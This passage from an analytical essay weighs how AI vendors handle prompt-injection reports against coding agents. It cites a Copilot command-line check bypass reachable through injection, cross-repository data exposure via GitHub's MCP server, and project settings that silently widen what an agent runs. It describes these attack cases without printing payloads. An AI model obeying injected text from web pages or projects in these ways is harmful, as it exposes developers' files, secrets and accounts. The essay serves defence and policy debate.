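GitHub does accept reports that meet this test. NVD's *CVE-2026-29783 Detail* describes a flaw in Copilot's command-line tool that let some commands pass the read-only check even though they did more than read. An attacker could have exploited it through prompt injection. GitHub fixed the flaw in version 0.0.423 because the check had misclassified the commands and an engineer could correct the check.

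The rules work less well when the user's permissions are very broad, as in the 2025 incident involving GitHub's MCP server. GitHub lists exposure of data across repositories among the effects that can make an injection report eligible. But under its more specific rule for the MCP server, eligibility depends on whether the token should have allowed the access. The token in the 2025 incident covered every repository involved, so a report of the same attack today would apparently be ineligible under that rule.

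The third premise is therefore often true, but it proves little. An agent that runs with the user's full access can do almost anything to their files without exceeding its permissions, and a tool with no sandbox cannot have a sandbox escape. If vendors count only breaches of limits they have promised, a vendor that promises less will count fewer vulnerabilities, while a careful competitor that adds a sandbox takes on a new class of reportable bugs. GitHub does better by limiting its hosted agent's environment to one repository and accepting responsibility for that limit.

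Microsoft considers whose data is at stake. According to TecnetOne, it declined reports about Copilot from a researcher named Russell because the behaviour crossed no defined boundary, affected only the user's own session and gave no unauthorised access to data. Microsoft's bounty rules from 2024 likewise excluded prompt injections that affect only the attacker. This is sensible when the person typing the injection is the only one affected. It does not help with indirect injection, because the session then belongs to the victim, and harm limited to that session can still extend to every file and account that a developer's agent is able to open.

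### The case for a narrow definition

The best reason to keep prompt injection out of vulnerability programmes is that nobody knows how to fix it completely. An engineer learns little from a report that another injected paragraph worked, because the vendor could train the model against that paragraph and a reworded version might still succeed. If each successful injection counted as a vulnerability, every version of every agent tool would have an unlimited number of open vulnerabilities, and customers could not use the list to decide what to update.

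A report about a failed check is much more useful than one showing only that a model obeyed a web page. It identifies code that somebody can correct, and a test can then keep the fault from returning. Reports of failed checks are already numerous. In May 2026, while Anthropic was reworking how Claude Code asks permission to run commands, it warned researchers that further reports of bypasses would probably be duplicates. Hundreds of reports about models obeying web pages would make the serious ones harder to find. For this reason, Anthropic sends reports about the model's responses, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), to a separate address.

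A vendor can define vulnerabilities narrowly and still act on the weaknesses it excludes. Willison noted in November 2025 that Google listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection in Antigravity's browser agent as known issues. Google paid no reward for reports of them but said it was working on them. This seems the most honest way to treat a weakness that a vendor cannot yet remove, since users learn that it exists and researchers learn not to report it again. On a smaller scale, Anthropic may pay $100, at its discretion, for a report that leads it to document a risk.

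### The case for a wider one

The vendor writes the threat model, the approval prompts and the default settings, and then judges vulnerability reports about them. It can declare a failure the user's responsibility even when its own design made the failure likely. It knows from its own data how people answer the prompts. If nearly everyone approves, a design that is safe only when users refuse at the right moment will fail often, regardless of who is formally at fault.

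The vendor is also the only party that can protect everyone at once. One change to how Claude Code describes an edit protects all its users. Without that change, users have to learn about the problem before they can protect themselves, and a vendor that rejects a report publishes no advisory about it. Adversa AI adds that each of Anthropic's fixes has dealt with a single project setting. It wants Anthropic to review every setting that lets a project expand what runs on the user's machine, and to accept such settings only from outside the project.

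Anthropic already gives some of those settings special protection. For example, one that turns off permission checks triggers a separate warning whose default answer is no. The settings in Adversa AI's report triggered no such warning. Anthropic replied that the settings act on different parts of the tool, and that an extra layer of defence in one part does not show that the other lacks a boundary. That may describe the software correctly, but a user deciding whether to accept a project cares more about what can happen to her computer, and on that measure Adversa AI's comparison is fair.

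Wanting to keep known model weaknesses out of the bug queue reasonably justifies GitHub's decision on the Copilot report, because the model obeyed hostile text and no check failed. It does not justify rejecting GhostApproval, where ordinary code could have displayed the correct file. TrustFall is less clear. The prompt contained nothing false, but it omitted the fact a cautious user would most have wanted to know, and a vendor can add that fact without solving prompt injection.

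### Standards bodies, employers and users

David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre supports part of each position. If models are inherently confusable, a vendor can reasonably decline to treat every successful injection as a new bug. But David C argues that designers should therefore limit what a confused model can do. Under the rule he quotes on dropping privileges, Copilot's command-line tool would have lost access to the developer's secrets while it read a stranger's web page, and her decision to have it read that page would have mattered much less.

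Guidance from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes advice on software security, favours vendors when a report reveals only a model's hidden rules. According to TecnetOne, OWASP says attackers can work out these rules by talking to the model, without obtaining the text of its system prompt. Such a report therefore exposes little that was safe to begin with, and a vendor should not rely on the rules to protect anything.

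The Copilot flaw's entry in the National Vulnerability Database, which the US standards agency NIST runs, identifies the faulty safety check as the vulnerability and prompt injection as one way an attacker could reach it. The entry does not assign responsibility, but separating the two in this way would help in most of these disputes.

Employers can close some of the gaps that vendors leave. An organisation can use Claude Code's centrally managed settings, which no project can override, to stop projects from approving their own MCP servers. In Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, Polyakov of Adversa AI says few organisations do this and the options are hard to understand. Heaton recommends keeping production passwords off developers' machines, giving the agent its own narrower credentials, and reviewing changes to agent settings as carefully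 as changes to code.

Anthropic recommends that individual users check proposed changes to critical files and run scripts and tool calls in a virtual machine, especially when the agent interacts with outside websites. Heaton advises against unattended modes for anything the user did not write. This advice is sound but demanding for a developer whose tool starts in a mode designed to interrupt her less.
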